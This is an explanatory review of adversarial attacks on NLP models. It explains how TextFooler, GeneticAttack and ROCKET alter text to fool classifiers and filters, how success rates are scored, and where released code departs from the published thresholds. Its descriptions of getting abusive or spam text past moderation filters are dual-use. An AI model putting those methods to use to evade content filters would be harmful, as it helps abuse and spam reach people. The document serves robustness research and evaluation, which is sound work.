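# Why Reported Gains in Adversarial NLP Are Often Artefacts of Evaluation

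## How an attack on a text model works and how its success is scored

An adversarial attack on a language model alters an input until the model gets it wrong, even though the right answer hasn't changed. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, use such attacks to find out how far they can trust a model's accuracy on ordinary test data. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the model under attack is called the victim model. In the most studied case, the victim is a classifier, such as a program that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative" and gives a confidence score for each label. The attack replaces a few words in a negative review with near-synonyms. A human still reads the review as negative, but the classifier now labels it "positive".

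Papers that introduce attacks report the attacks' success rates, and a new paper normally reports a higher rate than earlier ones. How meaningful that rate is depends on rules the researchers choose themselves, especially which alterations they permit and how long they let the attack run.

### Why "small" needs a definition in text

The idea came to NLP from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel value of a photograph by 0.007 on the victim network's scale, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to the eye, but the network's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as noted in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

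Their explanation is that tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's score. If a model scores an image by a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have an average size of m, then moving every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by ε × m × n. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the sum rises by 10.5. Because no pixel value moves by more than ε, ε defines "small" in a way that a computer can enforce and that, at low values, matches what people can see.

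Text has no equivalent of the ε that limits changes to an image. An attack can't move partway from "terrible" to "horrific", and a reader can see every substitution. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, add that replacing one word can drastically change a document's meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked what counts as an adversarial example in text and found many definitions in the literature. Anyone who attacks a text model has to specify a substitute for ε, usually a set of automatic rules about meaning, grammar or the number of words changed, and two research groups seldom specify the same set.

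### The four parts of an attack

A common way of describing attacks comes from a software library, which Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, built in order to run 16 published attacks in one framework. It splits each attack into four parts:

- The goal function decides from the victim's output whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted goal accepts any wrong label and a targeted one demands a particular wrong label. Against a translation system the goal might be to change every word of the output.
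- The transformation proposes changes, such as replacing a word with a neighbour from a thesaurus or swapping two adjacent letters.
- Constraints are automatic checks that an altered text must pass, for example a minimum similarity to the original or a maximum share of words changed.
- The search method decides which of the permitted changes to try, and in what order.

The transformation and the constraints together fix the search space, that is, all the altered texts that the attack may use. Write x for the original text, T(x) for any text that the transformation can make from it, and C₁ to Cₘ for the constraints, each of which returns true or false. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, then define the search space as

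S(x) = { T(x) : Cⱼ(x, T(x)) is true for every j from 1 to m }

and the task of the search is to find a member of S(x) that meets the goal. Before the constraints have removed anything, a text of W words with k possible replacements for each word has (k + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For a 20-word review and 8 replacements per word that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ texts. With 50 replacements per word it is about 1.4 × 10³⁴.

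No attack can try every candidate text, so the search method affects its success. The size of the search space also matters, whichever method is used. Each constraint excludes some texts that would have fooled the victim model. As Yoo and colleagues point out, a looser definition of an acceptable text keeps more of these and makes success more likely.

### TextFooler on one film review

Later work re-examines TextFooler more often than any other attack. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, tested it on several classifiers, including BERT, then a state-of-the-art pre-trained language model. One of their examples comes from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The setting is "black-box", meaning that the attacker cannot inspect the victim model but can submit any text and see the predicted label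 and confidence scores. Each submission is called a query.

TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. It deletes one word at a time, queries the victim, and records how far the confidence in the correct label falls. If the victim is 90% confident that the review is negative and 70% confident without "contrived", the importance of "contrived" is 0.20. If the deletion alone changes the predicted label, the formula adds the rise in confidence for the new label to the fall for the old one, which puts these words at the top of the list. The attack then drops stop words such as "the" and "from", leaving eight of the twelve words.

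The attack takes replacements for the top-ranked word from a word embedding, a table that assigns each word a vector, which is a list of some hundreds of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Opposites often occur in similar contexts, so plain embeddings can give them similar vectors too. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) shows that in a widely used embedding the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west", and that the five nearest to "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". An attack that used such an embedding could replace a word with its opposite, turning praise into criticism, and still be scored as a success.

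Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts the vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties. The first is high when listed antonyms lie too close together, the second when listed synonyms lie apart, and the third when words that began as neighbours drift apart. Afterwards the neighbours of "east" are "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". The repair is good but imperfect, since "afford" is now among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive". TextFooler takes up to 50 neighbours from this adjusted space whose cosine similarity to the original word (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) exceeds a threshold. Jin and colleagues report a threshold of 0.7, while the TextAttack version of the same attack uses 0.5.

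The attack then filters the candidates twice. The first filter keeps only words with the same part of speech as the original, which would remove "afford" as a replacement for "expensive". Some errors still get through, and Jin and colleagues report that "is biking" became "is motorcycle" because "biking" can also be a noun.

The second filter looks at the sentence as a whole. A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a single vector, so that two sentences can be compared by the angle between their vectors. TextFooler relies on the encoder that Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, released, which produces 512 numbers per sentence. They score the similarity of two sentences u and v as

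sim(u, v) = 1 − arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ) / π

so that vectors pointing the same way score 1 and vectors at right angles score 0.5. In TextAttack's settings for TextFooler the minimum is about 0.84, which allows an angle of up to 29 degrees.

Jin and colleagues write that this check compares each new version with the source text, but in their pseudocode and in TextAttack's settings, it compares each version with the previous, already altered one. A series of small changes can therefore pass even if the final version differs greatly from the source. TextAttack also skips the check for texts shorter than 15 words, so it would not apply the check to the twelve-word review above.

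Finally, the attack substitutes words in ranked order. For each word, it queries the victim with every candidate that survived the filters. If any flip the label, it picks the one whose sentence vector is closest to the original's and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word. It never returns to an earlier choice, which makes it a "greedy" search. If it runs out of words before the label flips, it has failed. On the film review, the attack flipped the label by changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully".

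To measure how much the ranking contributes, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random order and kept the share of altered words the same. Under this attack, BERT still classified 68.3% of short film reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% when the attack used the ranking.

### GeneticAttack

The attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which later papers call GeneticAttack, also uses a counter-fitted embedding and receives the same confidence scores as TextFooler. It searches by keeping a population of 60 altered versions of the text and combining them to produce new ones, whereas TextFooler improves a single version.

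The attack's basic step replaces one word. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and finds its 8 nearest neighbours, excluding any beyond a fixed distance. A language model trained on a billion-word corpus ranks these by how well they fit the surrounding words, and the attack keeps the top four. It then inserts the one that most increases the victim model's confidence in the wrong label.

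The attack makes the first generation by creating 60 copies of the original text and applying one such move to each. If the best member fools the victim, the search ends. Otherwise that member passes unchanged into the next generation, and offspring fill the other 59 places. To make each offspring, the attack draws two parents, favouring those that came nearest to fooling the victim, takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and applies the basic move once more. It stops after 20 generations, and it counts a text as a failure if it had to change more than 20% of the words in a film review or 25% in a sentence-pair task. In one published example, it changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying" throughout a review, "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters", and the victim's prediction went from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60% confidence.

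| | TextFooler | GeneticAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements per word | up to 50 neighbours | 8 neighbours, cut to 4 |
| Grammar and context | same part of speech | language-model ranking |
| Check on the whole text | sentence encoder | none |
| Cap on words changed | none | 20% or 25% |
| Search | greedy, one pass in order of importance | population of 60, up to 20 generations |

Under these rules, breeding raised the success rate on film reviews from 52%, for a simpler version that only repeats the basic move, to 97% for the full genetic search. The full search also needs many queries. Sixty members each test up to four candidates in each of 20 generations, which comes to roughly 5,000 queries when the attack fails.

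### The data sets

Papers in this field often use the same few collections of labelled text. Three test sentiment, meaning whether a review is positive or negative. IMDB contains strongly opinionated film reviews, which average 215 words. Stanford, which hosts the data, lists 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. Yelp polarity contains customer reviews of about 150 words, with one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. *Seeing stars* (Pang and Lee, 2005) introduced MR, a set of 10,662 extracts from film reviews, usually a single sentence each. Many papers call it Rotten Tomatoes, after the website that supplied it. In AG News, the model must sort news items of about 43 words by topic into world, sports, business, or science and technology.

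The remaining two datasets, SNLI and MNLI, test textual entailment. The model receives a pair of sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built SNLI by showing people photo captions and asking them to write the second sentence. If the caption is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true. SNLI has 570,152 pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English.

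An attacker has less room to change words in a short text. The second sentence of an SNLI pair has about eight words, so one substitution alters about an eighth of it, and a swap that would be harmless in a review can change the right answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of "a kid is running", which follows from a premise about a kid in a red hat but no longer follows if "kid" is changed to "girl".

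### The arithmetic of success

If a victim model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test texts before any attack, its original accuracy is 90%. The attack skips the 100 texts the victim already gets wrong and targets the other 900. If it makes the victim misclassify 720 of them, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked texts on which the attack succeeds, is 720 / 900 = 80%. After-attack accuracy is the victim's accuracy on the whole sample, with each successfully attacked text replaced by its altered version. The victim still classifies 180 texts correctly, so its after-attack accuracy is 180 / 1,000 = 18%.

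The two figures are tied together:

after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

A reader can use this formula to convert one paper's numbers into another's. When Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler took BERT from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR, the success rate is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or 86.6%. The formula also shows why papers should report success rate and after-attack accuracy together. An 80% success rate leaves an accuracy of 14% if the victim starts at 70%, but 18% if it starts at 90%. The first attack looks stronger by after-attack accuracy, although both have the same success rate.

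Most papers also report the share of words changed and the query count. The share of words changed is averaged over the successful examples. In the film review above it is 3 of 12, or 25%, compared with a mean of about 15% for TextFooler on the same data set and type of victim. The query count is the average number of queries the attack makes to the victim per text. Against BERT, TextFooler needed 166 queries for an MR sentence and 1,134 for an IMDB review. Some studies set a query budget, a maximum number of queries per text, and count the attack as failed when the budget runs out. Success rates under different budgets are not comparable, because a small budget may stop a slow search that would have succeeded with more queries.

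Jin and colleagues also report the average sentence-encoder similarity between original and altered texts. The same encoder filtered the candidates, so this average is hardly an independent check on the filter.

### When one attack outscores another

Jin and colleagues list a success rate of 99.7% for TextFooler on IMDB against 97.0% for GeneticAttack, and 95.8% against 70.0% on SNLI. They describe the comparison as using the same victim models and data. However, the GeneticAttack figures are identical to those Alzantot and colleagues had published, which were obtained under different conditions. On SNLI, GeneticAttack's victim model was a network that adds up word vectors, while TextFooler's was InferSent. GeneticAttack had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, while TextFooler could succeed with any wrong label. GeneticAttack also had a cap on the share of words it could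 change. On IMDB it had only 100 words of each review to work with, whereas the reviews in TextFooler's test averaged 215.

Any of these differences could change the score without a better search. A test in the TextFooler paper gives an idea of how much. Jin and colleagues switched off the sentence-encoder check and changed nothing else. BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, which raises the attack's success rate from 86.6% to 92.8%, and the attack needed fewer queries. The usual measures count both changes as improvements, even though the attack had also begun to make substitutions such as "mise" for "place" in "melrose place".

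The attacker's access to the victim can also differ, and the attack with the higher score sometimes has less access. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) reports a higher success rate than earlier attacks for a method that receives only the predicted label, without confidence scores. A higher score from less information is a clear gain only if the texts counted as successes had to pass the same checks. The checks differed between TextFooler and GeneticAttack, and Morris and colleagues later traced TextFooler's advantage to its looser constraints. When one attack scores higher than another, something besides the attack may have changed.

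## Competing definitions of a successful adversarial example

Morris and colleagues count an altered text as successful if it makes the victim model do what the attack's goal demands and satisfies every constraint that applies to the attack. Attack code applies much the same rule, but in their definition the constraints are conditions on the text itself, which both people and software can judge. So an altered review that passes TextFooler's sentence-encoder threshold but reads as nonsense doesn't meet the definition.

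### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four categories and illustrate them with a line from Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | the meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | the changes add no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
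| Overlap | the two texts share most of their characters | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | readers don't suspect an alteration | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

The last version is suspicious because the first recorded use of "gonna" dates from 1806, long after Shakespeare.

A text can meet one constraint and break another. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" takes four single-character edits, so it could pass a limit on edits even though it changes the meaning. The "gonna" version keeps the meaning but takes about ten edits. Morris and colleagues don't require every attack to meet all four constraints. In their review of earlier work, synonym attacks such as TextFooler and GeneticAttack are meant to meet all four, while attacks that misspell words sacrifice grammaticality and paraphrase attacks sacrifice overlap.

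The definition also leaves some cut-offs open. Morris and colleagues propose that people should, on average, at least "agree" (4 on a five-point scale) that the changes preserve the meaning. But they do not specify the largest acceptable share of judges who think a computer altered the text. They add that the setting matters, since a sentence that looks normal in a kindergartner's homework may look odd in an academic paper. Two research groups can therefore use the same definition and still count different texts as successes.

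### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

Researchers impose the semantics constraint mainly to keep the right answer the same. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) calls this answer the "should-be" output. If an alteration changes the right answer, a model that changes its answer to match has made no mistake.

A change that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If a classifier has to decide whether a passage is in Early Modern or Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but may change the correct label.

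The opposite case, in which a text keeps its label but loses some of its meaning, is more common. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) reproduces a review that begins "the film is hampered by its predictable plot and paper thin supporting characters". TextFooler changed this to "the film is restrained by its predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities". The complaint about the supporting characters has disappeared, but the review is still recognisably negative. In a survey reported in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), readers gave the correct label to 86.8% of the texts from one attack but rated its preservation of meaning at an average of only 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 4.

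Preserving the label is enough to show that a sentiment classifier has made an error, but it may not be enough for an attacker. If an attack changes "watches" to "clocks" in a spam email, the email is still spam, but it now advertises the wrong product.

This difference is easy to miss because papers use "validity" to name different measurements. For Dyrmishi and colleagues, a text in a classification task is valid if people give it the original label. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, use the word to mean that an altered text keeps what they call the adversarial meaning, such as the abuse in an abusive comment or the confidential facts in a leaked email. Their judges compare each altered text with its original and score it from 0 to 2.

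### Success against a translation system

A translation system produces a sentence instead of a label, so its output can be more or less wrong. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, propose that an attack on such a system should preserve the meaning of the input and destroy the meaning of the output. They point out that without the first condition, "he's very friendly" would count as an adversarial version of "he's very adversarial".

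Their criterion needs two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, s_src, is the similarity between the original input and the altered one. The second, d_tgt, is the share of the translation's quality that the attack destroys. If the system's translation has a similarity of a to a human reference translation before the attack, and a similarity of b afterwards, then

d_tgt = (a − b) / a, or 0 if b is at least as high as a

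S = s_src + d_tgt, and the attack succeeds if S > 1

The condition S > 1 is equivalent to d_tgt > 1 − s_src, which means the output has lost a larger share than the input. Dividing by a makes scores comparable between easy language pairs, where translations start out good, and hard ones.

In one example from Michel and colleagues, the attack misspells three words in the French input "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès", and the translation shrinks from "They direct it directly by engaging more cases" to "de plus". They measure similarity with chrF, a score that compares short runs of characters. The misspellings lower the input's similarity to the original by 19% (s_src = 0.81) and the translation's score by 84% (d_tgt = 0.84), so S, the sum of s_src and d_tgt, is 1.65.

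Their example of a failed attack exposes a weakness in the measure. The attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the system's translation went from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969." A French speaker can still read the input, and the new translation omits the month. But two typos in such a short sentence change many of its character sequences, so s_src is only 0.54. The reference translation begins "This is", and chrF scores the new output as no further from it than the old one, so d_tgt is zero. S is therefore 0.54, and the attack fails by a wide margin. The formula can also use human ratings of similarity, and a French speaker might well have scored this attack differently.

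Counting damage to the input as well as the output can change which attack ranks highest. Michel and colleagues ran three attacks on a French–English system, each replacing three words per sentence. The first could use any word, the second only words with similar vectors, and the third only misspellings. The unrestricted attack did the most damage to the output, at 25.6%, against 23.6% for misspelling. It also did more damage to the input, and its average S was just under 1.00, compared with 1.10 for misspelling. The measure may favour misspelling, because chrF rewards shared characters. When Michel and colleagues compared inputs with METEOR, a score that recognises synonyms, the similar-word attack preserved more of the input than misspelling did in Czech and German, though not in French.

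Because S is the sum of the two numbers, an attack that destroys half the meaning of the input still succeeds if it destroys 60% of the output. It would fail under Morris and colleagues' definition, where no amount of damage to the output makes up for a broken constraint. Michel and colleagues note that the formula needs adjusting for classifiers. A flipped label gives d_tgt = 1, so S exceeds 1 whenever the altered text has any similarity to the original. The threshold would have to rise to 1 plus a minimum similarity, which amounts to an ordinary semantics constraint.

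Other researchers later used these measures as rewards for training attacks, according to *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021). An attack trained to score well on one measure needs to be evaluated with a different one.

### Whether the change has to be imperceptible

Much of the literature takes from image research the idea that people shouldn't notice an attack. For text, *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the altered text looks the same, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same thing. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) treats imperceptibility as necessary and defends automatic proxies for it because human judgement is slow and expensive.

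Chen and colleagues dispute the condition itself. Someone who sends abuse through a filtered website wants the message to pass the filter and the recipient to understand it. The insult still works even though the recipient can see that the sender has tampered with the spelling. Chen and colleagues contrast this with PWWS, a synonym attack that changed "place" to "topographic" and "toaster" to "wassailer" in an offensive sentence, making it incomprehensible.

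They therefore rank the attacker's goals, putting fooling the filter, preserving the adversarial meaning and using few queries ahead of small changes and good grammar. They also assume that the attacker sees only whether a message passes, not the confidence scores that TextFooler uses.

To test these priorities, they built ROCKET, an attack that uses simple rules such as splitting a word with a space and adding unrelated words. They compared it with published attacks on a BERT classifier. The figures below come from a set of abusive tweets, but the score for how much of the abuse survives an attack also uses Wikipedia comments. BERT-Attack replaces words with ones generated by a language model, and DeepWordBug misspells words.

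| Attack | Success rate | Abuse survives (0–2) | Edit distance in characters | Grammar errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 0.87 | 11 | 0.03 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 0.35 | 22 | 0.06 |
| DeepWordBug (stronger setting) | 85.4% | 1.03 | 19 | −0.09 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 1.98 | 1,083 | 44.99 |

The best attack depends on which column is used to compare them. DeepWordBug has the highest success rate, but its texts lose much of their abusive meaning. BERT-Attack makes small, grammatical changes, but its average score of 0.35 for abusive meaning implies that at least 65% of its sampled texts kept none. ROCKET preserves the abuse almost perfectly, but its edits would exceed any reasonable limit.

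ROCKET's edit distance also raises doubt about how realistic the method is. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a sentence that ends in three repetitions of "peace". In the experiment, they appended the word 180 times to tweets that average 14 words. This added over 1,000 characters, when an ordinary tweet could hold 280. The result supports their point that an abusive message can survive very visible changes, but it is weaker evidence of what abusers on Twitter could have done.

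Dyrmishi and colleagues defend a version of the older condition. They argue that if a system's output reaches people, an attack on it should produce text that is both valid and natural, meaning that readers think a human wrote it. In one of their examples, an attack puts the name "Donald Hobo" into a fake news item. The altered item may get past a detector, but few readers will believe it. Their study leaves out misspelling attacks because readers notice misspellings easily and a spelling checker can often correct them. Chen and colleagues, however, consider misspelling attacks the most realistic because real users already write this way.

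### Different attackers need different constraints

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had approached the problem from computer security, mostly with images in mind. They start from the attacker's options and distinguish five cases:

- With an indistinguishable change, nobody can tell the altered input from the original. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need this and found no compelling example.
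- With a content-preserving change, the alteration may be obvious as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers only want to see the fight.
- A non-suspicious input can be anything that looks genuine. A banned visitor can wear any disguise that fools both the face-recognition camera and the guards.
- A content-constrained input can be anything that delivers a payload, such as an advertisement in a spam email.
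- An unconstrained input can be anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Goodfellow's ε limit on pixel changes set the pattern for much of this research. He and his co-authors write that it was meant as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems. They add that the best solutions so far do not seem to have carried over.

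These cases resolve most of the dispute over imperceptibility, because the people who see the altered input have different relationships to the attacker. The boxing viewers are on the attacker's side and accept any change that doesn't spoil the match. Morris and colleagues make the same point about readers of a pirated PDF. A guard opposes the attacker and acts on suspicion. Noticing odd spelling doesn't undo an insult for its target, but someone who notices it in a phishing email can delete the email. Chen and colleagues mostly describe attackers who only need to get a message across, while Dyrmishi and colleagues mostly describe attackers who also need the reader's trust. But Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent, and Dyrmishi and colleagues write that the right criteria depend on the threat model, meaning the assumptions about who is attacking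 what and how.

The two papers still disagree about hate speech. Dyrmishi and colleagues list it among the texts that have to get past human judgement as well as software. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a blog post about their study, gives the reason that visibly altered abuse won't convince a human moderator even if the filter misses it. This is true where a moderator reads the message before its target does. On a site that relies on the filter alone, or where moderators act only on complaints, abuse that passes the filter reaches its target without review, so Chen and colleagues have the better argument.

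Gilmer and colleagues also ask where the attacker's text comes from, a question that applies to both sides. Nearly all attacks in NLP alter a text from a test set. A spammer who wants to sell watches can write a new advertisement and has no reason to keep it close to an earlier one. According to the blog post, the survey predates the recent surge in large language models, which write fluent text that may arouse much less suspicion. These models also make it even easier to write a new text from scratch.

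Many researchers use adversarial examples to find a model's weaknesses or to train a better one, with no attacker in mind. A year after their security paper, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) turned to robustness testing in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* and described attacks as changes that preserve meaning. For training, the 2019 survey accepts invalid words and broken syntax if the purpose is to harden a model, while Chen and colleagues' security paper calls for small changes and high-quality text.

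An experiment by Michel and colleagues helps to decide between them. They trained a French–English system entirely on altered inputs and then tested it on ordinary sentences. Training on unrestricted word replacements lowered the chrF score from 55.7 to 53.4. Training on misspellings, which are visible errors, left the score almost unchanged at 55.6 and reduced the damage that a misspelling attack could do to the output from 23.6% to 15.7%. Michel and colleagues thought the unrestricted replacements probably lowered the score by changing the input so much that the reference translation was no longer correct.

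### What researchers have to state alongside a success rate

Suppose an attack gets 80 of 100 abusive or fraudulent messages past a filter. Of these, 60 keep their original meaning, and 30 of those 60 also look natural. The success rate is then 60% for an attacker who only needs to be understood and 30% for one who also needs to be believed. Most papers would report 80%, which is neither attacker's success rate. The two lower figures are minimums, because the attack stopped at the first text that fooled the filter. A search that applied the stricter rule might have found an acceptable text by continuing.

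To make an attack success rate interpretable, researchers need to name the kind of system under attack and say who reads the text afterwards, because these determine which constraints apply. Gilmer and colleagues ask security papers to justify their rules with at least one real system. Researchers also need to say what the attack must preserve (the label, a particular message or the full meaning), who or what judged whether it was preserved, and what cut-off they used. They should also report the attacker's access to the model and the query budget.

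The success rate also depends on which starting texts are counted. It usually leaves out texts that the model already gets wrong, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can submit unaltered inputs and wait for a mistake. If a filter misses 100 of 1,000 spam messages and an attack succeeds on 80% of the other 900, a spammer who doesn't mind which messages arrive gets 820 through, or 82%. The gap between the two rates is larger when the filter misses more unaltered spam.

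Recent papers have adopted these proposals only in part. *Q-FAKER* (2025) tests its attack on the security tasks that Chen and colleagues collected, but measures the altered texts' quality by sentence-encoder similarity, language-model fluency and added grammatical errors. Chen and colleagues had ranked the last two as secondary. Logical Hacking's *imperceptible black box adversarial perturbations* (2025) presents a word-level attack called SCALA and supports it with low rates of change, few grammatical errors and high semantic similarity. Such scores can't establish that readers would miss the change, since a reader would notice "gonna" in Shakespeare's line even though the altered version keeps the meaning and the grammar.

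## What audits of papers and released code reveal

A success rate depends on which changes the attack program accepts and on who, if anyone, looked at the results. Researchers have checked both by reviewing published papers and comparing papers with their code.

### Who judged the altered texts

Besides running their own study with 378 people, Dyrmishi and colleagues checked how the papers behind 15 attacks had used human judges. Three had used none: the paper on DeepWordBug and two on revised versions of GeneticAttack. Two didn't say how many judges they had used. The other ten had a median of four. TextFooler had two judges, BERT-Attack three and PWWS six. The only papers with more than six were GeneticAttack, with 20, and TextBugger, an attack that mixes misspellings with word replacements, with 297.

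All 12 papers with judges asked in some form whether people still understood the altered text in the same way. Six also asked about some aspect of naturalness, such as grammar or whether a computer seemed to have altered the text. (Dyrmishi and colleagues give this number as 12 in their introduction, but their table supports six.) Only three of the 15 papers asked about suspicion. Ten of the 12 showed their judges only texts from the attack the paper introduced. A paper could therefore report a higher success rate than an earlier attack without asking judges whether the earlier attack produced better texts.

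Even when people judged the altered texts, their verdicts didn't affect the reported success rate. Jin and colleagues had two native speakers judge 100 of TextFooler's film reviews and 100 of its SNLI pairs. The reviews came from an attack on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. Nobody judged the reviews from the attack on BERT, the model in the paper's title, although that attack had to change more words (16.7% compared with 14.9%). On SNLI, where the attack was on BERT, the judges' labels for the altered and original pairs agreed 85% of the time. Adjusting for this would lower the success rate there from 95.5% to about 81%, which is probably too harsh, since people also disagree about unaltered texts.

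### Three meanings of 0.5

TextAttack's version of TextFooler sets the minimum similarity for replacement words at 0.5 instead of the published 0.7, which widens the maximum angle between word vectors from 46 to 60 degrees. In a note in the code, the developers say they based the lower figure on the attack's released program and some test results. The attack considers at most 50 neighbours for each word, so the change only affects words with fewer than 50 neighbours above the published limit, for which the attack can now also consider more distant ones.

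The check on whole sentences has a stranger history. Jin and colleagues name the measure, cosine similarity, but give no minimum. According to the same note, the released program has a minimum of 0.5 and is meant to compute angular similarity (1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the sentence vectors in radians), but leaves out the division by π. It therefore requires

1 − θ ≥ 0.5, so θ ≤ 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees

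The attack's code omits the division by π when it converts the angle between two sentence vectors into a similarity score. Its threshold of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to 1 − 0.5/π = 0.841 on the correct scale, the value TextAttack uses. The error makes the attack stricter than its setting suggests. Anyone who corrects the formula but keeps the 0.5 threshold will accept a sentence even when its vector is at right angles to the original's.

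| How a program reads "at least 0.5" | Largest angle allowed | Same limit as a cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − θ, as in the released code | 28.6° | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity, as in the paper | 60° | 0.50 |
| 1 − θ/π, the correct angular similarity | 90° | 0.00 |

Later papers vary in how accurately they report these numbers. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, report converting 0.841 to a cosine of 0.878. *Lost In Translation* (2023) gives TextFooler's minimum angular similarity as 0.5, the unconverted number, and lists 40 candidate words instead of the original 50. Its experiments may well have used the right limit, but a reader who rebuilt the attack from that description would get the loosest version in the table. *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres* (2021) attributes the 0.84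 to the original TextFooler paper, which doesn't contain it.

A similar mix-up seems to have affected BAE, an attack in which BERT proposes the replacement words. The BAE settings in Morris and colleagues' *TextAttack* paper require a cosine of at least 0.936338023. To nine decimal places, this is 1 − 0.2/π, the value that a setting of 0.8 becomes after the correction for the missing π. The corrected number belongs on the angular scale, where it allows an angle of up to 11.5 degrees, but using it as a cosine raises the limit to 20.6 degrees.

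### Drift and short texts

TextFooler's sentence check compares each version of a text with the previous one, contrary to Jin and colleagues' description, so the text can drift from the original. In TextAttack, the setting that controls this, "compare_against_original", is switched off for TextFooler, and the library's source code for sentence encoders confirms the effect.

In the worst case, every substitution would turn the sentence vector by the full 28.6 degrees in the same direction. Three substitutions would turn it by 86 degrees and a fourth would take it past a right angle, yet each step would pass the check. Real substitutions turn the vector by less and in various directions, but TextFooler makes many of them, so the vector can still drift. Against BERT, it changed 22% of the words in AG News items, or about nine words in an item of average length. The check also covers only a 15-word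 window around the latest change, so it never assesses a long text as a whole.

Hauser and colleagues measured the effect of this setting by attacking BERT with TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of two data sets. They ran the attack without the sentence check, with the check as released, and with the same minimum similarity applied to the original text.

| Sentence check | Success rate on AG News | Success rate on Yelp |
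|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Against the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Against the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |

As released, the check stopped hardly any attacks. It lowered the success rate by a further 60 percentage points on AG News and 41 on Yelp when applied to the original text. The texts it removed were not necessarily bad, since a sentence encoder measures meaning imperfectly. But a reader who took Jin and colleagues' description literally would expect results closer to the last row than to the row above it. The study of text genres found a similar weakness, as lowering the minimum similarity from 0.84 to 0 made practically no difference to the number of successful attacks.

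The second setting is the exemption for texts shorter than the 15-word window, which TextAttack gives the maximum similarity score of 1. MR extracts average 20 words, so a fair number probably escape the check. Jin and colleagues found the encoder's scores less stable on texts of ten words or fewer, which is a reason for the exemption. But it removes the constraint from the shortest texts, where one changed word is the largest share of the text.

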